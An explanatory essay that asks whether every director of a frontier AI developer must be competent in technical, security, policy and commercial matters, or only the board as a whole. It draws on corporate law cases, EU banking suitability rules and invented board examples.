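# Should every director be competent in AI, or only the board as a whole?

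## What a frontier AI developer's board decides, and two ways to test its competence

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who meet several times a year and mostly have their main work elsewhere. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their boards are much like those of other companies, but the directors have to judge an unusually wide range of subjects. One meeting may cover a new model's test results, an attempt to steal the model, a new California statute and a request for several billion dollars' worth of data centres. Few people, and possibly none, know all of these subjects well.

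Rule-makers have answered this difficulty in two ways. An individual standard requires every director to reach a stated level of competence. A collective standard requires the members to have the needed competence between them, regardless of who has which part. European banking law contains both, and its term for a board that meets the collective standard is "collective suitability". Ordinary company law often has neither. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs boards in the US state where a great many large companies incorporate, sets only one qualification for directors, that they be natural persons (human beings). A company's charter or bylaws may add others.

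### Overseeing and managing

Delaware's statute lets a board run the business itself or direct the people who run it, and boards of large companies nearly always leave management to executives. The directors choose the chief executive and replace them if necessary, guide strategy, approve budgets, oversee large investments and review how the company handles risk. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023), a non-binding standard, lists all of these among a board's key functions. Some countries assign oversight to a separate supervisory board with no executives on it. Others, including the United States, have a single board on which executives and outsiders sit together.

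OpenAI's arrangements illustrate the difference. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a new model needs, and senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. This power helped OpenAI earn a joint top score on board oversight in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

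A director at a frontier AI developer normally reviews decisions that executives have already made. That probably takes less knowledge than making the decisions, but it is hard to say how much less, and much of the disagreement over standards for directors depends on the answer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for having this check, which is that managers on their own can chase short-term performance and ignore risks, while the board's particular task is to consider the longer term. The argument holds only if directors would notice when managers ignore a risk.

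An independent director has no job at the company and no close economic, family or other tie to it or its managers. The OECD considers independent directors most valuable where managers' interests may diverge from the company's, for instance over executive pay, succession or a takeover. Deciding whether to release a profitable but risky model looks like another such case.

A board committee is a small group of directors who look into one subject for the rest of the board, such as audit, pay or nominations. A safety committee, which covers the safety and security of AI models, is a newer kind. Under the OECD's principles, committees monitor and advise while the whole board stays responsible for the decision. Delaware's statute is looser and lets a board delegate all its powers, apart from a few reserved matters, to a committee of one director. Only three of the twelve developers in *Evaluating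 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* have a risk committee at board level. By comparison, *Recent Developments for Directors*, a memorandum by Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper from the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a committee. Most of those companies, however, use AI and do not build frontier models.

The full board decides by vote, and each director's vote normally counts the same regardless of what the director knows. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If only three directors on a board of five attend, two of them can decide a matter.

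### The four fields

The knowledge that overseeing a frontier developer draws on sorts roughly into four fields: technical, security, policy and commercial.

Technical knowledge covers how models work and what tests of them show. Developers commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and test each model against them. When a model scores under a threshold, the board has to judge whether it lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Campos and colleagues want testers to aim for an upper bound on what the model can do, putting in as much effort as a real attacker would. An outsider can easily miss a lack of effort, because a weak test can produce the same low score as a weak model. The judgement can also change within weeks. OpenAI first thought that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity,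 then gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that it does. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Security knowledge covers how to keep intruders out and prevent theft of the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A board has to ask which attackers, from lone criminals to states, the company could stop today, and whether that is enough for the model it is about to train. Campos and colleagues give an invented example of a rule. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must meet the third level on a scale of protection against theft, to keep the chance of damage on the order of $500 million under 1% a year.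 A director needs technical knowledge to ask whether 60% is the right trigger, and security knowledge to ask whether the third level is the right response. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between test scores, protections and risk remain hard to establish.

Policy knowledge covers law, regulators and the public's stake in what the company does. It includes the question of how much risk the company may impose on people who never agreed to it. In aviation the regulator decides this, and the US Federal Aviation Administration puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the level for AI too, but in 2025 they found developers setting it themselves, implicitly, through their choice of safeguards. Some rules have arrived since, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is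 the company's response to several of them, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A director now has to know what these rules require and what they leave the company to decide.

Commercial knowledge covers customers, competitors and capital. A board might have to decide whether to approve spending on data centres when the repayment plan assumes that the next model ships by spring. Directors of any large company would recognise this type of question, but at an AI developer the release date also affects safety. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run begins, partly because an approaching release deadline creates pressure to compromise on safety. A director who approves the budget without understanding this has made part of a safety decision unknowingly.

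### The standards, written on a table

Put the directors in rows and the four fields in columns. The entry r(i,j) is the rating of director i in field j, from 0 to 3. Let 0 stand for no useful knowledge, 1 for enough to follow a briefing, 2 for enough to question a specialist closely, and 3 for a specialist's own knowledge. The standards then become conditions on the table:

- The individual standard requires r(i,j) ≥ f for every director i and every field j, where f is the floor.
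- The collective standard requires, in every field j, at least n directors with r(i,j) ≥ c.
- The mixed standard requires both, with f below c.

A designated expert is a director whom the company appoints to supply expertise in one field. This is the case n = 1 in that field alone. Thompson and colleagues describe the same or a similar arrangement, in which boards recruit directors with AI expertise.

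The individual standard depends on the lowest number in the whole table. The collective standard depends on the n-th highest number in each column, and every number below that one can be zero without changing the result. If n is the full size of the board and c equals f, the two standards are the same. The mixed standard needs f below c because otherwise any board of at least n members that passed the individual part would automatically pass the collective part.

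Take f = 1, c = 3 and n = 1, and compare two boards of five.

| Director | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Board A has a 3 in every column, so it passes the collective standard, but it fails the individual standard because each of its eight directors has a zero in at least one field. Board B has no zeros, so it passes the individual standard, but it fails the collective standard in all four fields because none of its directors has a 3.

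Suppose both boards hear that a new model scored well under a threshold. On Board A, A1 can ask how hard the testers tried, but A3 and A4 cannot judge whether the answer is good. On Board B, everyone follows the presentation and B1 presses the presenter for a while, but all five would probably miss a subtle fault in the testing.

The ratings add up to 24 on each board, so an average would not distinguish them. Adding the ratings is doubtful anyway, because a new director might get from 0 to 1 with a few days of induction training, whereas getting from 2 to 3 can take a career.

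Board A passes the collective standard only narrowly. It would fail if the standard required two directors rated 2 or higher in each field, because only A1 has that rating in the technical field. The standard also rates the whole board, but Delaware's default rules let any three of the five directors hold a meeting. A3, A4 and A5 could therefore approve a release with technical ratings of 0, 0 and 1 and no security knowledge among them.

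Article 91 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, as reproduced by the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires each member of a bank's board to have enough knowledge, skills and experience for their own duties. It also requires the board collectively to be able to understand the bank's activities and main risks. This is roughly a mixed standard, but it has no single floor f. According to the EBA's *Draft Joint Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability of Members* (2026), executive members need different knowledge from members on the supervisory side, so the floor depends on the role. The EBA wrote this draft with the EU's securities regulator to replace guidelines from 2021, and the consultation that EBA (2026) announced in February closed on 25 May.

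### What else suitability covers

Such rules require more of a director than competence. In the EBA draft, suitability also includes good repute, honesty, integrity, independence of mind and the ability to give the job enough time. Under the definition, only knowledge, skills and experience can be held "individually and collectively with other individuals". Each director must meet the other requirements personally because, although an engineer on the board can make up for a lawyer's ignorance of engineering, an honest director cannot make up for a dishonest one. Nor can a director with spare time read the papers for a colleague who sits on nine other boards. Article 91 therefore limits a director of a significant bank to one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones.

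These rules define independence of mind as the capacity to assess and challenge managers' decisions. Passing the formal tests of independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it. Competence may conflict with formal independence, since many of the people who know frontier models best have presumably worked for a developer or own shares in one. A1 could be a leading authority on model testing and also the chief executive's old business partner, and the partnership would not change the ratings.

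Knowledge is the only quality that the banking rules allow directors to hold collectively. Whether that is wise at a frontier AI developer depends on how A1's knowledge affects a vote of five directors. Should every director have to meet a minimum standard in all four fields, or is it enough that each field has at least one director who knows it well?

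## The case for a standard every director must meet

Supporters of an individual standard begin by noting that a director who knows nothing about model testing has the same vote on a release as a colleague who has spent a career on it. On Board A, for example, the policy specialist, A3, cannot judge a new model's test results and can only decide whom to believe. If A3 believes the executives, A3 is no longer checking them. If A3 believes A1, the strongest technical director, A1 in effect has two votes. A4 is in the same position as A3, so A1 may well control three of the five votes, which is a majority.

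Directors in every company reasonably trust specialists, but supporters worry about a director who has no means of noticing that a specialist has gone wrong. Board A also has only one specialist, A1. If A1 is ill on the day, Delaware's default rules let the other directors go ahead. A1 may also make a mistake, or may be the chief executive's old business partner and go easier on the executives than a stranger would. A collective standard requiring one specialist in each field doesn't protect against any of these problems.

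Some invented numbers show what the other directors could add. Suppose that when the testing has a serious fault, A1 misses it one time in ten. If the other four can only defer, so does the board. If each of the four instead knows enough to have a 30% chance of noticing what A1 missed, and those chances are independent, all four miss the fault with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the board's failure rate drops from 10% to about 2.4%. But if all four rely on the same slide, and so all see the fault or all miss it, the rate drops only to 7%. Most of the gain therefore depends on directors examining the evidence independently. Both figures also assume that a director who notices something speaks up and the others listen, an assumption that research on deference in groups has tested.

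The other main argument concerns responsibility. Courts can hold directors personally liable for decisions the board took together, and it seems unfair, or at least odd, to make people answer for a decision that nobody required them to understand. Another way to remove the unfairness would be to make each director answer only for their own field, so that A3 would be liable for policy mistakes and A1 for technical ones. Supporters of a standard for every director reply that most of the board would then have no reason to read most of the papers.

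### Understanding and expertise

People who argue about competence for directors often have two different bars in mind. A bar of understanding requires a director to follow a specialist, question them and tell a good answer from an evasive one. A bar of expertise requires the director to be able to do the specialist's work. On the scale from 0 to 3, understanding lies between 1 and 2, and expertise is 3. The two come apart in each of the four fields:

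| Field | A director with understanding can | A director with expertise could |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | ask how hard the testers tried to draw an ability out of the model, and judge the reply | design and run the tests |
| Security | ask which attackers could steal the weights today, and what would stop them | find the weak points in the defences |
| Policy | ask which safeguards the law requires and which the company chose | advise on how a regulator will read the statute |
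| Commercial | ask what happens to the repayment plan if the model ships six months late | build the financial model |

Opponents tend to argue against requiring every director to be an expert, and they are right. A New Zealand court rejected a similar requirement when the regulator prosecuted the directors of Feltex Carpets, whose accounts had broken new accounting standards. Justice Doogue took the regulator to be arguing, in effect, that directors should have had the qualifications to check the accounts against the standards themselves, which she called utterly unrealistic. The standards were a specialism within a specialism, and even auditors took hard questions about them to their own firms' technical experts. She found that the directors could rely on advice, even though their advisers had been applying the old standards.

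Requiring every director to be an expert in all four fields would also leave very few candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one experienced executive in five could question a specialist closely in any given field, which is a rating of 2 and still short of expertise. If the fields were independent, the share who could do so in all four would be 0.2⁴, or 16 in every 10,000. The fields are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but many of the additional candidates would have learned the four subjects together in senior jobs at a frontier developer. A board of such people would be knowledgeable, but its members might hold the same assumptions and quite possibly own stock in the same companies.

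The objection is much weaker against a standard that requires only a modest understanding of AI, because directors can reach it after appointment. Willingness to learn then matters more than what a candidate already knows, so a lawyer, an economist and a retired general could all sit on the same board. To be credible, supporters therefore have to defend this modest standard, and the legal rules closest to their position mostly set a similar one.

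### Centro and the duty to read the accounts

The fullest judicial statement of the position comes from an accounting case about Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres. On 6 September 2007 its board approved accounts that showed about A$1.1 billion of interest-bearing debts due within a year, when the true figure was about A$2.6 billion. The accounts of a sister trust showed no such debts, when it had A$598 million. The accounts also left out the group's guarantees, given after the balance date, of about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the company regulator, sued the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the six non-executive directors.

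In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that every one of the directors had broken the law. They had a respectable defence. The managers and the auditors, PwC, had both assured them that the accounts complied, and neither had told them that the rule for classifying debts had recently changed. An auditor with more than forty years' experience testified that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executives to catch a failure to comply with accounting policies. But the directors knew about the debts and the guarantees, and if they had read the accounts with these in mind, they would have noticed a problem and asked about it.

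Justice Middleton set the standard at understanding the accounts. Directors need to know the basic accounting concepts and terms, read the accounts for themselves and compare them with what they know about the company. They need not know every accounting standard, check the figures or repeat the audit. The directors in this case did not have to identify the error correctly; asking management the right question would have been enough. The judge distinguished the Feltex case because ASIC was not claiming that the directors should have done everything themselves.

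He also wrote that a board should have people from different backgrounds, but that no director is there only to speak for one subject, and each must pay attention to anything in the company's affairs that ought to prompt a question. A poor education does not entitle a director to an easier standard. The Federal Court of Australia cited an earlier case in which the court refused to make that allowance for a director who had left school at 14 and worked mostly as a market gardener.

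The defendants warned that such a duty would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. Justice Middleton thought competent people would keep coming forward, because directors are generally well paid and hold prestigious positions. That is a sensible guess for a duty concerning a familiar kind of document, but a weaker guide to frontier developers, where the subjects are newer and fewer people already know them.

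Nobody tested the Centro directors' knowledge before they joined the board. In this model, the regulator and the court check it years later, when something has gone wrong. The consequences were also milder than the judgment might suggest. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia declared that the chairman had contravened the law, refused to relieve him of liability and ordered him to pay a share of ASIC's costs. According to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*, the chief executive had to pay A$30,000, the chief financial officer was banned from managing a company for two years, and the six non-executives received only declarations and costs orders. The Australian Institute of Company Directors wrote in *Much ado about nothing* that it expected many of its readers to be somewhat relieved.

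The judgment also left open exactly how much financial knowledge directors need. Justice Middleton acknowledged that directors perhaps ought to know accounting practice and standards more generally, but declined to decide. The law firm Clayton Utz complained in *ASIC v Godfrey* that some level of financial literacy was now compulsory but nobody knew what level. A later judge still relied on the principle in a case where the central issue was a lack of understanding of financial matters.

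Centro strongly supports the argument that each director has an individual duty, but it gives weaker support for an individual competence standard. Justice Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and the concepts they needed as "not complicated". They would have passed any reasonable entry test, but they failed to use what they knew. They all relied on the same processes and advisers, so they all missed the same errors. A minimum level of knowledge would not have helped unless somebody also made them apply it.

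Still, the duty assumes that directors have the knowledge to meet it. A court can blame a director for not asking why a debt due in six months is listed as long-term, because any director can quickly learn what a current liability is. It could hardly blame A3 for not asking how much effort the testers made if A3 had no way of knowing that effort affects the score. Frontier model testing has few conventions as settled as the rule that a debt due within twelve months is current. Someone would have to write down the field's basic concepts before anyone could hold directors to them.

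### A German minimum for every member

German law had set a minimum standard for each supervisory board member three decades earlier. In its Hertie judgment of 15 November 1982, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, considered the case of a supervisory board member who wanted an outside expert's help in examining the auditor's report. It held that each member must have, or acquire, the minimum knowledge and skills needed to understand and properly assess all the business that normally comes up, without outside help.

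The words "or acquire" matter for the objection about the pool of candidates, because they let a company appoint someone who still has to learn. They matter more in Germany than in most countries, because employees elect some members of many large companies' supervisory boards. A shop-floor representative and a banker can sit on the same board and have the same duties, and a minimum that both can reach does not obviously make boards alike.

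Hertie is stricter than Centro in that members must manage without help, but more lenient in that it covers only normal business. At a clothing company, selling a whole division would be unusual, and members could reasonably want an expert's help with it. At a frontier AI developer, new models and their test results come up regularly, so the Hertie minimum, applied literally, would require every member to understand an ordinary test report without help. That is closer to 2 than to 1 on the scale from 0 to 3. No German court appears to have applied the minimum to an AI developer, so this is an extrapolation.

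Outside regulated industries such as banking, no authority examines German supervisory board members on their knowledge before they take their seats. Members instead face liability afterwards, and that liability has grown. Hopt (2019), in *Der Aufsichtsrat*, treats additional duties and stricter civil and criminal liability as a consequence of the supervisory board's increased importance. German lawyers use the term *Plausibilisierungshaftung*, roughly "liability for checking plausibility", when a member who is not a lawyer faces a legal question. *Das aktuelle Stichwort* (2022), also in *Der Aufsichtsrat*, recommends further training to any member who has not heard of it. The term fits a standard based on understanding, since someone can check whether an answer is plausible without being able to produce it.

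### Pension trustees

UK law sets an individual standard for the trustees of workplace pension schemes. Much like outside directors, these trustees oversee specialist work done by actuaries, lawyers and fund managers. Part 5 of the Pensions Act 2004, *Occupational and personal pension schemes*, requires every individual trustee to be "conversant with" the scheme's own documents, such as the trust deed and the statement of investment principles. The Pensions Regulator's *Trustee knowledge and understanding* (2005) interprets "conversant" as having a working knowledge.

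Trustees must also know about pensions and trust law, funding and investment. The Pensions Regulator's *Knowledge and understanding* requires them to know enough to exercise their role properly. New trustees have six months from their appointment to reach that level, according to The Pensions Regulator's *A quick guide to Trustee knowledge and understanding personal development*. Their votes presumably count during those six months too.

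Trustees mostly check their own knowledge. The Pensions Regulator, in *Governance of knowledge and understanding*, expects them to review it at least once a year, look for gaps and record how they filled them. The normal consequence of falling short is thus more study. The law firm Irwin Mitchell adds that the chair of trustees must explain in an annual statement how the board meets the requirement and how the trustees' combined knowledge enables them to do their work. Each trustee must meet the requirement individually, but part of the reporting covers the trustees as a group.

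The opposite objection here is that the standard may exclude hardly anyone if trustees judge for themselves whether they know enough and can fix any gap by studying. Supporters can accept this, because the aim is for every trustee to reach a working knowledge. A rule can achieve that without turning anyone away, much as a compulsory safety course can work even if everyone passes. Evidence about training, rather than the rule's wording, is needed to show whether trustees learn what they need. An annual self-review is a weak check on trustees who do not know what they are missing.

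### Facebook's privacy committee

The closest American example of such a standard applies to only one committee at one company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy settlement by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to change how its board oversees privacy. The terms are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which a judge entered on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC.

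Facebook had to create a privacy committee made up entirely of independent directors, who must all meet a set of "Privacy and Compliance Baseline Requirements". Each member must be able to understand corporate compliance programmes and to read and understand privacy policies and procedures. They must also have any other privacy and compliance experience reasonably necessary for the committee's work. Only this last requirement calls for experience, which an induction course cannot supply, and the amount needed is decided case by case.

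The order does not explain why every member must meet the baseline, though a single expert would have been easier to find. The committee's powers suggest a reason. Managers brief the committee every quarter on privacy risks, and the committee also meets, without managers present, the outside assessor who reviews Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook cannot appoint or remove the assessor without the approval of a majority of the committee. This rule is meant to protect the assessor from managers, and a similar one protects the compliance officers from removal. If one member understood the assessor's findings and the others deferred to the managers, the managers could get the committee to approve the removal of an assessor they disliked. A safety committee that deals with outside evaluators of AI models would face much the same risk.

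Unlike the Centro or the pension rules, the order requires directors to be checked before they start. A separate, independent nominating committee decides whether each person meets the baseline, no later than the day of appointment. But the committee also has to judge what satisfies the baseline. The US District Court for the District of Columbia did not prescribe an exam, a qualification or a minimum number of years of experience, and a committee could probably approve most senior lawyers in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* notes that two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented because they doubted that the order as a whole would constrain Facebook's privacy practices.

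The order also makes Facebook, rather than its directors, answerable to the FTC and the court for any breach, and it expressly leaves the directors' own legal duties unchanged. If a committee member turns out not to meet the baseline, the board can remove them from the committee, but only if the nominating committee recommends it. A Facebook director who barely understands a privacy report therefore risks losing a committee seat under the order, whereas a Centro director who did not read the accounts had to face a judge.

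### How much every director would have to know

Under the four rules, supporters must choose what level to require. Most people could reach a rating of 1 in every field, and a director with that rating can follow a briefing. But the Centro directors did roughly that. A director needs something nearer to a 2 to catch an apparent error and ask about it, and requiring a 2 in all four fields brings back the problem of the small pool.

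The most defensible standard for every director is probably narrow in subject but fairly high in level. Justice Middleton asked the directors to know the basic elements of the one or two accounting standards plainly relevant to the accounts in front of them, not to have a general command of accounting. By analogy, every director of a frontier developer would need to understand the few things a release decision depends on: what the capability thresholds are, why a low score may reflect weak testing, which safeguards the model needs and what the company loses by waiting. A policy specialist could learn these without becoming an engineer. An individual standard has little to offer on subjects such as the security of the company's chips or the finer points of a new statute, which would still be left to the directors who know them best.

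## The case for judging the board as a whole

A director has no authority alone. The board acts by discussion and vote, so one director cannot approve or stop a release, however well or badly they understand the test results. Supporters of a collective standard therefore want to test whether the directors, between them, can understand the decision in front of them.

A collective standard lets far more people serve. Under the earlier assumptions, one senior executive in five could question a specialist closely in any given field. Only 16 in 10,000 could do so in all four fields, but about 5,900 could do so in at least one (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), and a collective standard could admit any of them. The difference matters most for rare knowledge. Few people have spent years defending networks against foreign intelligence services, and a company that finds one willing to join its board would be foolish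 to reject her because she cannot read a financing plan. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a collective standard, since the most defensible individual standard asks for much less than a 2 in every field. But even a modest minimum for each director makes a specialist spend her first months on subjects her colleagues already know.

Some useful qualities, such as diversity, also belong only to groups. Five former engineers from the same laboratory could each pass a demanding exam, and no single result would show that all five had learned to trust the same kind of test. In their draft EU guidelines on directors, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the EBA do not make diversity a criterion for judging any one member, but they expect banks to consider it when choosing members, because a wider range of experience reduces groupthink (ESMA and EBA, 2026).

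Another invented example shows when specialists do better than generalists. Suppose a release proposal hides one serious fault, which may lie in any of the four fields. On a board of five generalists, each director has a 30% chance of noticing it. On a board of specialists, the director whose field contains the fault has an 80% chance, and the others have none. If the generalists succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, slightly better than the specialist's. But suppose that in a share q of cases, the generalists all rely on the same slide, and so all notice the fault or all miss it. Their chance falls to about 0.83 − 0.53q, and the specialist does better once q passes 6%. If the specialist catches only 60% of faults, q has to pass about 44%. Directors who read the same papers probably often miss the same things. The specialist's advantage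 still depends on colleagues acting on the warning, and only studies of real boards can show how often varied boards do better.

A collective standard is also easier to meet when the company's needs change. If a new model turns out to be far better at hacking than the last one, security becomes a larger part of the directors' work. The board could then recruit one or two people who know the subject, whereas an individual standard would require every director to learn it or leave.

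### The rule in European banking

EU banking law has the most developed test for judging a board as a whole. ESMA and EBA trace the rules to the financial crisis, when weak oversight and challenge by supervisory board members at some banks contributed to excessive risk-taking. Under the law, a bank's "management body" is the people who run and oversee it, including executives and outside members, whether they sit on one board or two.

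Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive provides that "the management body shall possess adequate collective knowledge, skills and experience". "Adequate" means enough to understand the bank's activities and main risks. The body's overall composition must also reflect a broad range of experience. The 2024 revision added that the body must understand the impacts the bank creates in the short, medium and long term, taking environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors into account. Neither version specifies a number of experts or a list of qualifications.

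The collective test is added to the individual one, which requires members to "possess sufficient knowledge, skills and experience to perform their duties". A bank cannot use one member's expertise to excuse another who falls short. The National Bank of Belgium, a banking supervisor, says in *Collective suitability* that an assessment of expertise in principle always relates to an individual. For a board seat, the assessor then also checks whether the board would have enough expertise with that person on it.

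The individual test may soon become broader. The current guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Adequate knowledge, skills and experience* (2021), require each member to have an appropriate understanding of the areas for which the members are collectively accountable, including areas that are someone else's responsibility. The 2026 draft adds that these include every area on the list for the collective test. That list covers areas such as accounting, capital markets, law and information security, including the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

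This addition would rule out zeros in the table of directors and fields, so Board A would fail. The draft requires only understanding "at a level commensurate with their responsibilities", which for an outside director is probably closer to a 1 than a 2. Still, every member would have to learn something about each item on the list of what the board must know together.

### How an assessment runs

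If the only outside director who knows information security retires from a bank's board, the draft guidelines require the bank to reassess the board's collective suitability, even if it has not yet found a replacement. A change in business model, strategy or risk appetite also requires a reassessment. Without any such change, significant banks must still reassess every year and smaller ones every two years.

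The bank then compares the board it has with the board it needs, using either the matrix template from ESMA and EBA or its own method. It assesses the executives and the outside members separately, so an executive who knows security does not make up for a lack of that knowledge among the outside members, who are supposed to challenge the executives. The board needs "a sufficient number of members with knowledge" in each area to discuss decisions, so one expert is not enough. The bank must also check whether the board's specialised committees are adequately composed, because a committee may do most of the work on a subject.

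Next, the bank finds a candidate and collects evidence, such as diplomas, references and interviews. The nomination committee, or the outside members where no such committee exists, evaluates the evidence and considers what the candidate would add to the board as a whole. A degree or a certain number of years in a post is not enough. ESMA and EBA expect an analysis of what the person did in earlier jobs.

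The bank sends its conclusions and the supporting documents to its supervisor. For large banks, EBA (2026) has proposed technical standards that set the minimum content, covering the candidate's own knowledge and the board's collective knowledge. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026), a law firm summary, adds that the questionnaire covers ten years of experience in banking and finance, relationships with other board members and financial obligations to the bank. The candidate and the bank both sign statements that the information is accurate.

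The supervisor has up to four months to decide, and can pause that period while it waits for more documents. It can interview the candidate and observe a board meeting. In some countries, a candidate can count as approved if the supervisor hasn't responded by the deadline. Some countries assess members only after they take their seats. Large banks there must apply at least 30 working days in advance for executives and the chair, but an ordinary outside member, like the one in this example, could vote for months before the supervisor decides.

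The two tests have different consequences when the bank finds a gap:

| | Individual test | Collective test |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank compares | the member's knowledge, skills and experience with the duties of the post | the members' combined knowledge, skills and experience with what the bank's activities and risks require |
| What follows from a failure | the bank must not appoint the person, or must replace them, unless the gap in knowledge is easy to remedy and the bank remedies it | the bank must take corrective measures in good time |
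| Typical remedies | training the member, or finding somebody else | recruiting, training, replacing members or dividing duties differently |

A weakness in the board's composition does not necessarily make any one member unsuitable, so directors may all keep their seats when the board falls short collectively. The bank must tell the supervisor about any material shortcoming, what it will do and by when. If that is not enough, the supervisor can order training, a new division of tasks or a change in the board's membership, with a deadline. It can also impose penalties and, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors would seldom want to go that far over a missing security expert, and the usual result is presumably a training plan or a recruitment search.

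Most of these details come from the draft guidelines. The consultation on them closed in May 2026, and EBA (2026) has since published 17 responses, mostly from associations of banks and other financial firms. By mid-July it had not published final guidelines and still listed the 2021 version as in force. *Consultation Papers on the suitability package* (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov, 2026), presented at a public hearing in April, gave the end of February 2027 as the target for the final text.

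### Whether every member must know about climate risk

The consultation's sharpest disagreement over individual and collective knowledge was about climate. ESMA and EBA wrote in the background section of their draft that ESG factors, including climate change, form part of the knowledge requirements for members of the management body, but did not specify whether they meant each member or the members together.

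The European Banking Federation's *EBF comments to the ESMA/EBA draft joint GLs* (2026) argued that the AI competence requirement should apply to the management body as a whole, not to each member. A *Response to consultation on draft Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines* that also raises the concerns of cooperative regional banks makes the same point in nearly the same words. The banks had some reason to worry, because Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, told Spanish firms in its *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines* that AI, information technology risks and ESG factors "must now be part of a member's knowledge requirements". But Simmons & Simmons, summarising the same draft, describe competence in technology and AI as something the board must have collectively.

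The banks' reading fits the directive's wording better, because Article 91 mentions ESG factors in the requirement for collective knowledge. But the same article obliges banks to train board members on ESG and technology risks, and it would be odd to require training in a subject that members could ignore. The draft's operative text also supports the individual reading, since ESG is on the collective list and every member must have an appropriate understanding of everything on that list.

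In practice, the dispute is about whether eight members of a nine-member board could leave climate to the ninth. If the bank lends heavily against houses on a flood plain, eight members who cannot follow a discussion of flood risk will be voting on loans they do not understand. If it does little such lending, training all nine in depth is probably a waste. More broadly, the banking federation complained that detailed rules encourage box-ticking and make it harder to recruit "the diverse and skilled profiles" that banks need. The federation has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it also asked what would go wrong without the guidelines, which is a fair question about any test of directors.

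In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs how financial firms manage their computer systems, already requires each member of the management body to keep up enough knowledge to understand and assess technology risk. The response that raises cooperative banks' concerns quotes this duty without disputing it, but proposes requiring "adequate" rather than "thorough" understanding of AI and computer systems. It also objects to including threat-led penetration testing, in which hired testers imitate real attackers, in the template for assessing boards, arguing that the subject is too technical for directors. That objection is reasonable from a small bank but would be much weaker from a frontier AI developer, where a release may depend on whether hired testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

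### A combination of skills, with no supervisor

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council writes for listed companies, sets a much lighter collective standard. Under the Code, the board and its committees should have "a combination of skills, experience and knowledge". Companies report how they have applied the Code's principles, and they may depart from its more detailed provisions if they explain why. Shareholders vote on the directors, normally every year, and the Code does not require a supervisor to approve them, although UK banks face separate rules.

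Board B has a combination of skills, but so does almost any group of people, such as five lawyers who practise in different areas. An EU bank has to write down the skills its activities require and compare its members against them, so its board can fall short. A company applying the Code decides for itself which skills count, and may well choose the ones its board already has. The Code is more specific about audit committees, where at least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience and the committee as a whole should have competence relevant to the company's sector. It has no such provision for AI or security.

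The lighter approach is cheap, and a company can change its idea of the right mix as quickly as its business changes. But it depends on shareholders noticing a bad mix and caring about it. Shareholders in a frontier AI developer would have good reason to notice a shortage of commercial knowledge. They have less reason to worry about a shortage of security or policy knowledge, because much of the harm from a stolen or badly tested model would fall on people who own no shares. Lawmakers would therefore probably have to assign someone outside these companies to check that their boards meet a collective standard.

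### Who answers for a gap

Critics say that a collective standard blurs responsibility, because the board can fail without any director breaking a rule. If the board misreads a test report, A3 can say that testing was A1's subject, and A1 can say that the whole board voted.

The EU's answer for banks relies partly on dividing up duties. A bank must assign every material role on its management body to a particular member, and it uses written statements of individual duties when it assesses suitability. But these statements describe the duties of executives. The duties of outside members are harder to divide because their main task is to question executives about everything. The same is true of outside directors at a frontier developer.

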